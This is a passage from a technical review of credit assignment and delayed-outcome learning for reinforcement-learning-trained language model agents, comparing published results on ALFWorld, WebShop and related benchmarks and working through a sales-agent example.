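| GraphHCA | GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

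Baseline scores differ between papers by more than many of the claimed improvements. With the 7B model on WebShop, GRPO scores 66.1% in the HCAPO paper but 75.0% and 75.4% in the later ones. HCAPO scored 73.8%, which is 7.7 points above GRPO's score in its own paper but slightly below GRPO's scores in the later papers. Its gain on ALFWorld is more reliable, because it beats the highest GRPO score from any of these papers by 8 points with the larger model and 9 with the smaller.

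This happened because papers copied results from earlier papers. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from the original GiGPO paper. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took theirs from Cheng and colleagues, whose GRPO scored much higher, and copied HCAPO's figures from Tan and colleagues. The GraphHCA paper has its own figures for GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, but its HCAPO row matches the original exactly.

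Published results for the same method can differ for several reasons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduces GACA, reports that an updated version of the shared training software sets the WebShop limit at 30 steps instead of 15. Papers also differ in how long they train and which checkpoint they report. GiGPO has two versions, one of which skips the division by the group's standard deviation (*SAPO*, 2026). The HCAPO paper uses the version with the division. The GACA paper quotes higher WebShop scores for GiGPO, 67.4% and 75.2%, which probably come from the other version. Compared with those scores, HCAPO is ahead with the 1.5B model and behind with the 7B model.

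There seems to be no independent rerun of HCAPO, RELACE or GraphHCA. The closest thing to a replication is in *MileGPO* (2026), which reran the comparison methods GiGPO and GraphGPO because neither had finished improving under its published settings. On WebShop, GiGPO reached 76.2% and GraphGPO 74.8%, whereas the table ranks GraphGPO higher.

The WebShop results vary too much between training runs to establish an advantage over GraphGPO. RELACE leads GraphGPO by 0.8 and 2.0 points, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 3.9 points between runs, while GraphHCA ties it in one comparison and leads by 0.4 points in the other. On ALFWorld, the two methods lead by 2.3 to 4.7 points, at success rates above 95% that leave little room for improvement.

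### Does the outcome itself help?

GACA does about as well without ever showing the model the outcome. It measures how surprising each response was under the policy, relative to the rest of the run. It relies more on GiGPO's comparison within a state for the more surprising responses, and more on GRPO's score for the whole run for the others. The 1.5B model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop, and the 7B model reached 98.2% and 83.6%. The ALFWorld scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run. After 150 updates, as many as HCAPO used, the 1.5B model scored 92.2% on ALFWorld.

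As a control, the GACA researchers shuffled the surprise scores among the steps of each run, which kept the same weights but assigned them to the wrong actions. Success on ALFWorld dropped from 96.9% to 88.5%. A similar control for HCAPO or RELACE would put an unrelated outcome in the prompt. If the agent learned just as well, the gain would have to come from something other than hindsight. Tan and colleagues varied only the weight of the whole step-level term, and success rose steadily from 72.8% without it to 87.0% at full weight. Removing that term also removes the discounting, so the test cannot separate the effect of hindsight from that of discounting.

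### What the scoring costs

Scoring recorded text is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of an action at once but must generate them one at a time.

| Method | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Score each action with the outcome in the prompt | 8.3% of training time |
| RELACE | Score each action with the outcome in the prompt | 6.85 of 86 seconds per update (8.0%) |
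| GraphHCA | Build the graph and calculate credits | 0.14 seconds per update (0.06%) |
| GACA | Reuse probabilities already on record | 0.09 of 372 seconds per update (0.02%) |

The measurements come from different hardware and settings, but that can't explain such a large difference between rescoring and counting. Still, an 8% overhead is modest and, on its own, a weak reason to prefer GraphHCA. GraphHCA's need for repeated states matters more in practice. ALFWorld and WebShop describe the same room or page in the same words every time, which makes states easy to match. An agent that holds long conversations or edits a large program may never see the same state twice, and GraphHCA would then reduce to GRPO. HCAPO doesn't have this limit because it doesn't match states.

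### Self-distillation

A separate line of work rescores answers with feedback in view and skips the hindsight ratio's link to reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), by Hübotter and colleagues, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. The same model then rescores its original answer with the feedback in the prompt, and training moves its ordinary predictions toward the informed ones. *DemoPSD* (2026) writes the loss for an answer $y$ as

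$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot|x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where the second distribution, the teacher, stays fixed during the update. Lowering this loss amounts to a policy gradient update in which each token has its own advantage, as *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains. For a token that the model sampled, the advantage is

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

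SDPO's credit for a single token has the form of a log hindsight ratio. If an error message shows that line 12 used the wrong variable, the tokens of that variable become less probable given the message and lose credit, while the rest of the program mostly keeps its credit. SDPO can learn from the details of a failed answer this way. HCAPO and RELACE cannot, because they multiply their ratios by a reward of zero.

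SDPO is also riskier than HCAPO. In HCAPO, the reward still determines whether a run counts as good, and the prompted score only shifts credit within the run. SDPO's whole training signal is how the feedback changes the model's probabilities. If the feedback were only "this succeeded" and the prompted probabilities were exact, SDPO's target would be the success-conditioned policy that Russo analyzed, with its guarantee of improvement. That guarantee doesn't carry over to prompted probabilities that nobody has checked.

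*MulFeRL* (2026), an outside paper, implemented SDPO as a baseline, with written criticism from GPT-4o as the feedback. The teacher in this implementation is a slightly delayed copy of the model, which makes training more stable. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) also describes SDPO as using a delayed copy.

### Using hindsight to choose what to try next

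HCAPO and RELACE can only redistribute credit among actions that the agent happened to take. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, also use hindsight to collect better comparisons. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and the training data include the correct answers. After each turn, TreeHCA measures how probable the model now finds the correct answer $y^*$, averaged over its $J$ tokens:

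$$\delta = \frac{1}{J}\log \pi(y^*|\text{after the turn}) - \frac{1}{J}\log \pi(y^*|\text{before the turn}).$$

This stands in for the log of $\Phi(s')/\Phi(s)$. It accounts for what the search returned and doesn't require repeated states. But a model can become more confident of the answer without becoming more likely to give it, so $\delta$ is also a proxy.

TreeHCA goes back to the turns where $\delta$ was lowest, tries several alternatives and continues with one, favoring those with high scores. This selection would make the starting point look better than it is, so the method gives favored branches less weight when averaging results. Suppose two alternatives score 2 and 1, and TreeHCA picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Weighting their results by 0.75 and 1.5 makes both count equally on average. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this correction is exact for a single choice,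 but the full algorithm uses a simplified version that also includes the original branch.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, TreeHCA answered 44.9% of questions correctly with a 3B model, against 44.3% for HCAPO. The HCAPO figure again comes from Tan and colleagues. A test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, is more informative about hindsight because it changes one part of the method at a time. With a 4B model, branching where $\delta$ was low gave 51.8%, branching where the model was most uncertain gave 51.2%, and branching at random gave 49.0%. Each figure comes from one training run. Across three runs of the full method, scores on this benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the test cannot show that using the answer to choose where to branch is better than using the model's uncertainty.

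## Do these methods help when successes are rare?

Agents trained on ALFWorld and WebShop soon succeed in most runs, but the sales agent wins only about 20 contracts from 1,000 proposals, and the other 980 earn nothing. Methods that reweight actions therefore have very few successes to learn from, however they calculate the weights. Relabeling can use the failures, but it helps only if practice at other tasks carries over to the original task.

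### How many proposals the agent needs

Suppose the agent wants to tell the 1% success rate of standard proposals from the 3% rate of tailored ones. A common standard is a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. The number of proposals it needs of each type is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_B - p_A)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.039}{0.0004} \approx 765.$$

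That is about 1,530 proposals in all, which would win about 31 contracts. With 1,000 proposals, the test would detect the difference only about 62% of the time. The earlier figure of 16 contracts was based on a looser standard. With that many contracts, the average result is two standard errors from an even split, but about half of samples that size would fall short.

Like action-influence, the number of contracts needed depends mainly on how much better one option is. The number of proposals needed also depends on how rare contracts are. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.3%, the agent would still need about 31 contracts but would have to send more than 15,000 proposals to get them.

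An agent can start learning before the difference between the two types of proposal is statistically significant. After 100 proposals of each type, the tailored ones will have won more contracts 78% of the time, the same number 13% of the time and fewer 9% of the time. The agent will therefore usually favor tailored proposals, but it can start out favoring the other type.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that no algorithm can avoid this limit if it learns only from outcomes. Suppose a method must use the results of eight proposals of one type to determine whether their success rate is 1% or 3%. If both rates are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible method is wrong 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

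### Counting hindsight probabilities

Hindsight credit assignment cannot get around the shortage by working backward from the contracts. In the earlier example with 20 contracts, a counted hindsight ratio gave back the ordinary success rate, and the same happens with any other counts. If $k_a$ of $K$ contracts came from the $n_a$ proposals of type $a$, out of $N$ proposals in all, the 2019 theorem gives

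$$\hat Q(a) = \frac{K}{N} \times \frac{k_a/K}{n_a/N} = \frac{k_a}{n_a}.$$

If the agent divides by the policy's exact probability of 0.5 instead of the observed share $n_a/N$, the two estimates differ slightly whenever the split is uneven. For tailored proposals, the hindsight version then has about 1.5% more variance.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that an agent can assign credit quickly after a rare outcome if its hindsight distribution is accurate. But training a classifier to estimate that distribution accurately requires examples of the rare outcome. With 20 contracts, the estimated share of tailored proposals has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the ratio for standard proposals could easily be estimated at 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5.

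Any improvement over counting must therefore come from something else, possibly generalization. For example, a network that has learned from contracts with software companies could make better estimates for banks. An ordinary value network can generalize too, so hindsight helps only if it is easier to learn to predict the action from the outcome than the outcome from the action.

The agent can also learn from intermediate states that several actions can lead to. For example, if customers sign only after a meeting, and are equally likely to sign whichever proposal led to it, the agent can estimate the value of a meeting from all its meetings, instead of separately for each proposal.

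The third source is what a language model already knows. HCAPO and RELACE use this knowledge when they prompt the model to rescore its actions, and a model trained on text about sales may well rate tailored proposals higher. This prior helps before any contracts arrive, but it can be wrong. If a wrong prior is as strong as the evidence from 30 contracts, the agent needs about 1,500 proposals just to offset it.

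### Groups in which every run fails

GRPO learns by comparing runs in a group, so it needs at least one success and one failure. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ runs contains both with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, this is highest when half the runs succeed. When successes are rare, most groups contain none:

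| Success rate | No success in 8 runs | In 16 runs | In 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

For the same total number of runs, larger groups waste fewer runs but don't produce more successes. At a success rate of 2%, one group of 64 and eight groups of eight both contain 1.28 successes in total on average.

For the sales agent, 85% of groups of eight would therefore have no effect on the policy. (Each group would have to consist of similar customers, since a customer can receive only one first proposal.) Of the groups that contain a contract, 93% contain exactly one. In those groups, the winning proposal scores +2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38. One contract in four follows a standard proposal, so roughly a quarter of the useful groups push the agent toward the worse type.

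HCAPO and RELACE do not help when successes are rare, because their hindsight ratios multiply a reward of zero. In Chakrabarti and Indurthi's formulas, a failed run can still lose credit if another run succeeded from the same state, but not if every run in the group fails.

Groups with no correct answer are common even in mathematics, where models succeed far more often than the sales agent. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with groups of 16 answers. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still contained none at the end.

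LENS penalizes wrong answers more when the model is more confident in them. For a question with a single correct answer, a wrong answer that the model gave probability $\pi$ gets a reward of $-\pi/(1-\pi)$, which is −1 at a probability of 0.5 and −0.11 at 0.1. This pushes the model to try less likely answers. LENS improved on GRPO mainly on hard problems. It suits questions where a failure rules out an answer, but a failed proposal rules out almost nothing, because even tailored proposals fail 97 times in 100.

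Failures can also contain details that a reward of zero leaves out. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a programming problem on which all eight attempts failed. Four ran out of space without running any code, a fifth was cut off after one failed call, and three built their solution on the same kind of mistake. GRPO learns nothing from this group. The paper's method shows a copy of the model what went wrong and uses that copy as a teacher, much as SDPO does. The sales agent gets no such details from a customer who doesn't reply.

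### Giving less weight to thin evidence

When a success does occur, a method can at least avoid giving it too much weight. In an example from Li and colleagues, eight runs pass through the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and also succeeds. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, gives B a score of +0.38 and A an average of −0.05, although a single run is poor evidence that B is better.

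Their method, evidence-calibrated policy optimization (ECPO), first pulls each action's average return $\bar G_a$ toward the average $\mu$ for the state:

$$\tilde\mu_a = \frac{n_a \bar G_a + \kappa\mu}{n_a + \kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 2$, the estimate for B falls from 1 to 0.92, while A stays at about 0.86. ECPO then standardizes these estimates, multiplies them by a reliability weight, and adds the product to the GRPO score. The weight is small when runs that took the same action had very different results.

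ECPO's formulas reduce B's credit less in this example than the description suggests. The first step pulls the estimates together, but standardizing then divides by their smaller spread, so B's score is 1.34, compared with 1.40 without the first step. The reliability weight would cut B's credit to about 0.03, but Li and colleagues list a minimum weight of 0.5 for states at least seven steps into a run. With that minimum, B gets +0.67, more than under GiGPO. Their proof that ECPO reduces the credit for lucky actions to a third or less assumes that standardizing uses the same scale in both methods.

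Compared with GiGPO, ECPO raised the 1.5B model's success rate from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. The 7B model gained 1.1 and 2.3 points, respectively. On ALFWorld, the 1.5B model also gained 4.7 points with groups of four and 3.9 with groups of ten. ECPO also gives the same score to every run that took the same action from the same state, which averages out what happened later. Part of the improvement may come from this change.

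None of these experiments tested rare successes. On ALFWorld, the GiGPO agent already succeeded 12.5% of the time before training, and ECPO outperformed GiGPO only after about step 60, when GiGPO's success rate was between 33% and 48%. For the sales agent, the first step would not change the standardized scores in a group with four proposals of each type and one contract, which would be +1 and −1 either way, and there is nothing to adjust in a group with no contracts.

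Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, call ECPO's approach heuristic and derive a weight from an explicit goal, which is to make the average squared error of the credit as small as possible. Under their assumptions, the best weight for a state is

$$w^*(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[R]},$$

the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. In one ALFWorld group, the agent had to cool a pot but washed it instead. It did this four times, and one of those runs succeeded anyway because of later actions. GiGPO gave the washing a score of +4.13 in the successful run and −0.74 in the others. AdaStep reduced these to +0.86 and −0.56.

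For the sales agent, this share is about 0.005, so the best weight is too. This small weight keeps the agent from overreacting to a single contract, but the agent still needs just as many contracts to find out which proposal is better.

### Relabeling failures on a task the robot cannot do

Every run achieves something, so relabeling can get a signal even from a group in which every run failed. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* tests this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method, LfH, works as follows:

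1. The robot attempts a task eight times. If the average reward is below 0.8, LfH picks one of the failed runs at random.
2. A vision-language model watches the video, with a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction for what the robot did. It can also answer "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object.
3. The same model grades all eight runs on the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
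4. GRPO trains on both the original group and the relabeled one.

Grading all eight runs on one instruction makes their scores comparable. It also keeps some failures at the new task in the data, so lucky successes are less misleading. In the earlier example, a random jump lands on any given square 1% of the time. If LfH relabeled a group of eight such jumps with the square that one of them hit, the group would show a success rate of about 13%. This is still far above the true 1%, but in hindsight experience replay every relabeled jump counts as a success.

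The robot chose its actions under the original instruction, so training needs a correction. The exact correction, from hindsight policy gradients, multiplies together the ratios for every step so far. On these runs, the median product was about two trillionths, and one in six was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. LfH uses only the ratio for the current step, which has a median of 0.94, but this introduces some bias.

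In one simulated task, the robot had to close a microwave and at first never succeeded. GRPO's success rate stayed at 0%. LfH trained on new instructions such as "Pull the microwave door open" and "Put the mug inside the microwave", and its success rate reached 60% by step 60 and later 94%. Shuffling the new instructions among groups, while keeping the runs and rewards the same, resulted in a 0% success rate. The accuracy of the labels therefore mattered, and nonzero rewards alone were not enough.

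On 40 further simulated tasks, where the robot succeeded occasionally from the start, LfH reached GRPO's best performance after 6 training steps, while GRPO took about 30. On a physical robot that had to put a green container in a bowl, LfH raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. This result comes from one task on one robot, but the gap is large.

Results also depend on how the relabeled runs are used in training. An earlier method that imitates them reached 1.5% on one set of tasks after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH.

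These were favorable conditions for transfer. The physical robot often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was, so it could already pick things up but didn't connect the words to the right object. Relabeling its failures as "pick up the tape" corrects that mistake. The simulated tasks also used familiar scenes and objects with new instructions. The sales agent can already write both types of proposal, so it has little to gain from this kind of transfer.

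LfH also depends on varied failures. If the robot keeps making the same useless movement, there is little to relabel.

### Goals that stay out of reach

Lyu and Sato (2024), in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that hindsight experience replay "cannot fundamentally solve" the sparse-reward problem. The method relies on random exploration to reach the goals that matter, and the chance of reaching them falls exponentially with distance. For example, in a maze with 20 junctions and two choices at each, a random walker who never turns back gets through about once in a million attempts.

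Relabeling can still work when the goal is distant. Hindsight experience replay solved long bit-flipping puzzles, whose targets random exploration almost never reaches, because learning to flip a bit helps with every target. Relabeling fails when reaching the goal requires a step that the agent never takes and that no easier goal teaches. The robot arm that never lifted the box was one such case, and the household agent that rarely examined objects by accident was close to one.

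Lyu and Sato's remedy is to add transitions that never happened. When the agent moves from one place to another, their method also stores the reverse move, along with a goal the agent reached earlier in the run. This improved learning in several mazes, especially symmetrical ones, but it requires every move to be reversible.

A stronger model can also supply the missing step. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPLICE, a method that acts only when every run in a group fails. The stronger model reads one failed run and its test results, picks a point to step in, and writes three short alternatives from there. The agent in training then continues three times from each alternative. SPLICE drops any alternative from which the agent never succeeds and trains the agent to imitate the rest.

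On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.2% before this training, 15.9% after GRPO and 25.7% after SPLICE. Among training tasks that the model initially failed, GRPO recovered 8.1% and SPLICE 18.9%. Much of the improvement comes from access to the stronger model, because imitating its complete solutions and then using GRPO gave 24.4%.

SPLICE needs an environment that can resume from the chosen point, and up to nine further attempts for each failed group. A coding agent can restore a saved copy of its files and rerun the tests, but the sales agent cannot return a customer to the moment before the proposal arrived.

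## What goes wrong when the outcome arrives months later?

In the calculations so far, the sales agent had the result of every proposal. In practice, each result takes six months to arrive. Meanwhile, the agent keeps sending proposals, its policy changes, and other people and events affect whether customers sign. Each of these causes a different error, and more data will not fix all of them.

### No contract yet does not mean no contract

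Suppose customers decide quickly about standard proposals (A) but take longer over tailored ones (B), because more people have to read them. Two months after a batch goes out, all the contracts from A have arrived, but only a fifth of those from B. The recorded success rate is then 1% for A and 0.6% for B, so an agent that counts a missing reply as a failure will wrongly rank A above B. Its hindsight ratios will also be wrong. B accounts for only 37.5% of the contracts so far, so its ratio is 0.75 instead of 1.5.

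The simple remedies don't work well. Comparing proposals of the same age makes no difference here, since both types are two months old. Excluding customers who haven't answered would leave only signed contracts. Waiting the full six months gives the right success rates, but they describe the market as it was half a year ago.

Advertisers have the same problem when they predict whether someone who clicked on an ad will buy. In a benchmark dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of purchases came on the first day and the rest came over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). Waiting 30 days for complete results leaves the model out of date, but counting every click as a failure until a purchase arrives biases it.

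Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, instead estimates the chance of a purchase and the waiting time together. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a customer with features $x$ will ever buy, and let $S(e|x)$ be the probability that an eventual buyer takes longer than time $e$. The probability of having heard nothing by time $e$ is then

$$1 - p(x) + p(x)\,S(e|x).$$

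The first part, $1 - p(x)$, covers customers who will never buy, and the last term covers those who will buy later. Chapelle assumes that waiting times follow an exponential distribution whose rate depends on the customer and the ad.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, fit an extended version by alternating between two steps. The first estimates how likely each silent customer is to buy eventually, and the second refits the model with that probability as a fractional purchase. For tailored proposals after two months, $S$ is 0.8. If the eventual success rate is 3%, a silent customer will still sign with probability

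$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.8}{0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.8} \approx 2.4\%.$$

Adding these fractions for the silent 99.4% of customers to the 0.6% who have already signed gives 3% again. A procedure that starts from 0.6% reaches 1.08% after one round and approaches 3% with more rounds.

This calculation took the waiting times as given. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows why they matter by writing the success rate so far as the eventual rate times the share of successes that have arrived. If the rate so far is 0.6%, the eventual rate could be 3% with a fifth of the successes in, or 0.6% with all of them in. The agent can't tell which from early results alone, so it has to learn the waiting times from older proposals. If tailored proposals are new, there are no older ones, and the agent has to use the waiting times for something else and assume that customers take about as long over tailored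 proposals.

Waiting times are also hard to model. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real waiting times are often not exponential, and they estimate the distribution's shape from the data. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) note that waiting times also differ between advertisers and can change over time.

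Even a simple count of recent waiting times can mislead. Suppose half of all buyers take one month and half take five, and a company sent 100 proposals five months ago and 900 last month. Nine out of ten contracts that arrive now took one month, so long waits look rare. TWICE corrects for this by weighting each possible wait by the number of purchases predicted from the clicks made that long ago, using predictions stored at the time of the clicks.

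In an eight-day live test on the advertising system of the video app Kwai, TWICE raised conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over a system that already corrected for delays. Purchases counted if they came within 30 days of the click. The method assumes that waiting times stay the same within a group of similar ads, an assumption that is harder to rely on over six months.

An incomplete record still removes some of the uncertainty about an outcome, and *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) measures what share it removes. For tailored proposals after two months, the share is about 16%, because a few customers have signed and the others' silence slightly lowers the chance that they will. In the problems Gaikwad constructs for the proof, the number of examples a learner needs is inversely proportional to this share, so the agent would need about six times as many two-month records as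 complete ones. The proof covers outcomes that are about equally common, so this is only a rough guide when contracts are rare.

### Old ratios and a new policy

Suppose the agent has learned from its first contracts and now sends tailored proposals 80% of the time. Its overall success rate rises from 2% to 2.6%, and the correct hindsight ratio for B falls from 1.5 to $3/2.6 \approx 1.15$. An agent that mixes old and new numbers can go wrong in two ways:

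| Estimated success rate | Standard (A) | Tailored (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 3% |
| Old ratio × new overall success rate | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| (Old hindsight probability ÷ new policy probability) × new overall success rate | 3.25% | 2.4% |

The first mistake inflates both estimates by 30% without changing their order, but the second reverses the order. Tailored proposals led to 75% of the old contracts, and dividing that share by the new 80% gives a ratio below 1, so the agent would learn to avoid the better proposal.

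The agent can avoid both mistakes by taking all its numbers from the same period. The old ratio times the old success rate, $1.5 \times 2\%$, still gives 3%. It can also update the old hindsight probabilities by multiplying each by the new policy's probability for that action, dividing by the old policy's, and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Before rescaling, this gives $0.75 \times 0.8/0.5 = 1.2$ for B and $0.25 \times 0.2/0.5 = 0.1$ for A. After rescaling, B's share is 92%, and dividing that by the new policy's probability for B, 0.8, gives the correct ratio of 1.15.

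This works because the agent makes only one decision per customer. In a longer run, the outcome also depends on the agent's later actions, so the correction needs the same unstable product of ratios that hindsight policy gradients use. No published work seems to have tested such a correction for hindsight ratios.

In general, off-policy correction reweights old results to match what the new policy would do. In the example, each result from B gets a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and each result from A a weight of 0.4, which gives a weighted success rate of 2.6%. But reweighting cannot supply missing experience. If the old policy never sent tailored proposals, there are no results to reweight. If it sent only 20, they probably won no more than one contract, and giving those results more weight doesn't make them more reliable.

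The correction also requires the recorded probabilities to be accurate. If salespeople sometimes overrode the agent and sent tailored proposals to customers they knew were keen, those customers' real probability of receiving one was higher than the recorded 50%. Reweighting also cannot correct for changes in customers' behavior since then.

### What to record when the agent acts

Much of this information is easy to save when the agent acts and hard or impossible to reconstruct six months later.

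| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The customer file as the agent saw it | Keeps later entries, such as meeting notes, out of the agent's apparent reasons for acting |
| The probability of every available action | Supplies the denominator of the hindsight ratio and the weights for off-policy correction |
| The model version, prompt and sampling settings | Identifies the policy that acted and lets someone rescore the action |
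| The exact text sent | Shows what "tailored" meant at the time |
| The date of the action and of the latest check for an outcome | Separates a failure from a result that is still pending |
| The definition of success and its time limit | Keeps results from different months comparable |
| Later calls, discounts and overrides by staff | Helps separate the proposal's effect from other causes |

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built around records of this kind. Its agents search the web and estimate the probability of an event due the next day. The system stores the question, the searches, the results and the forecast, then adds the outcome and the reward a day later. Forecasts start at 8 p.m. and results come in at 8:30 the following evening, so the model is updated only about once in between. If the outcome took six months to arrive, the agent could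 be many updates away from the model that acted, or run on a different model.

When a language model writes the proposals, the probability of sending a tailored proposal is different from the probability of writing one particular text. If a new model finds each of 300 tokens 5% less likely than the old one did, the whole text is about one five-millionth as likely. Correcting for the exact text would give the old result almost no weight. A better method is to pick the type of proposal at random first, record the probability of that choice, and then let the model write. The correction then involves only the choice between A and B. But it assumes that the new model's tailored proposals are about as persuasive as the old one's, and only new results can confirm that.

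### Other people and other causes

Over six months, many things besides the proposal affect whether a customer signs. Some, like the advertising campaign in the earlier example, push the ratios toward 1 and add noise, which a baseline can partly remove if someone has recorded the source. Others depend on the proposal itself and can lead the agent to the wrong explanation of the outcome.

Suppose tailoring has no direct effect on customers. They sign 1% of the time if nobody calls them and 5% of the time if a salesperson does, and salespeople call half the customers who receive a tailored proposal but none of the others. Tailored proposals then succeed 3% of the time and standard ones 1%, as in the original example, so a log of only proposals and contracts looks the same in both cases.

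Because the agent picks the type of proposal at random, the 3% correctly measures the success rate of tailored proposals under current conditions. But those conditions can change as the agent learns. With an even split of proposals, the salespeople call a quarter of all customers. If the agent sends only tailored proposals and the salespeople have no time for more calls, the success rate will be 2%, not 3%. Off-policy correction cannot predict this drop, because it works only if each action keeps the effect it had before.

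*SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a version of this problem at the electric car company Li Auto. A model ranks potential buyers, and salespeople concentrate on the ones at the top. Some people buy because they were already keen and others because a salesperson spent time on them, so a model trained on past sales learns a mixture of the two. It may favor people who are easy to follow up with but not very interested in a car.

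SalesLoop's reward may make this worse. The reward for the same sale is about a tenth as large if the earlier model ranked the buyer 1,000th instead of first, so it favors buyers who already had the salespeople's attention. It also falls steadily with time and reaches zero for a sale on day 30. A reward like this would penalize the sales agent's tailored proposals only because customers take longer to answer them.

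Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, have a language model judge the causes. Their sales agent talks to merchants on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform, and keeps a list of selling strategies. After each conversation, the model labels the outcome as due to the strategy, due to outside factors, or uncertain. Only outcomes due to the strategy count toward the agent's confidence in it:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1 + \text{successes}}{2 + \text{successes} + \text{failures}}.$$

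This removes noise if the labels are right, but it can greatly inflate confidence if the model wrongly attributes failures to outside factors. A strategy with 3 successes and 97 failures should get a confidence of about 4%. If the model attributes 90 of those failures to outside factors, the confidence rises to 33%.

In a live test with more than 30,000 merchants in each group, SPAR's conversion rate was 15.8% higher than that of the same language model without a memory or a list of strategies. The gain was 9.6% with a list that never changed, so learning from outcomes probably helped. The live test didn't include a version that removed only the labels, so their contribution is unknown.

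### Two rounds of learning a year

If outcomes take six months to arrive and the agent waits for each set before changing its policy, it gets two rounds of learning a year. At that rate, HCAPO's 150 training updates would take 75 years. Even exact success conditioning, which needs five rounds to choose tailored proposals more than 99% of the time, would take two and a half years.

To make a single choice, the agent can send all of the roughly 1,530 proposals it needs for a reliable comparison without waiting for earlier results. At ten proposals a day, sending them takes five months, and the last results arrive 11 months after the start. But each test that builds on earlier results, such as trying a new version of the winning proposal, still takes another round.

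Theorists measure the effect of delay on *regret*, which is the reward an agent loses compared with always making the best single choice. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that this effect depends on whether success rates change over time. If they are fixed, delay adds an amount to the regret that depends on the largest number of results outstanding at any one time. At ten proposals a day, about 1,800 results are outstanding after six months. If half of those proposals are standard, the agent loses about $900 \times 0.02 = 18$ contracts before it learns anything. This loss occurs only once, however long the agent goes on selling.

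In the adversarial case, where success rates can change in any way at all, delay multiplies the regret bound. The method of Joulani and colleagues runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm and gives each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. If $f(n)$ bounds the regret after $n$ decisions without delay, and at most $G$ results are outstanding at once, the new bound is

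$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right).$$

For many algorithms, $f(n)$ grows with the square root of $n$, so with 1,800 outstanding results the bound is about 42 times as large as without delay.

Later work has improved the adversarial bound. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reports that the best possible regret for a choice among $K$ options over $T$ decisions is of the order of $\sqrt{TK} + \sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. The bound no longer multiplies the number of options by the delay. With 100 types of proposal and the same six-month wait, it falls from about $424\sqrt{T}$ to $52\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constant factors, but the improvement is much smaller with only two types.

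*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) proves that when success rates are fixed but depend on features of each option, delay again adds a single term to the loss. This term grows with the largest average delay of any option and doesn't depend on the number of features. The result requires the delay to be unrelated to the outcome. The sales agent meets this condition if it reads every result after exactly six months, but not if it uses contracts as soon as they arrive, because a success may then show up after one month while a failure always takes six.

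Real markets fall between fixed and adversarial. At Li Auto, promotions around the Chinese New Year can change the number of potential buyers by 40–60% and bring in more casual browsers. An agent whose outcomes arrive after six months would be learning from those holiday customers in the summer. It also needs to keep sending some standard proposals, because otherwise it would never find out if they had become the better choice.

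Intermediate results can shorten the wait, and the possible benefit grows with the delay, according to the regret bounds in *Impatient Bandits* (2025).

### Agents that learn from real outcomes

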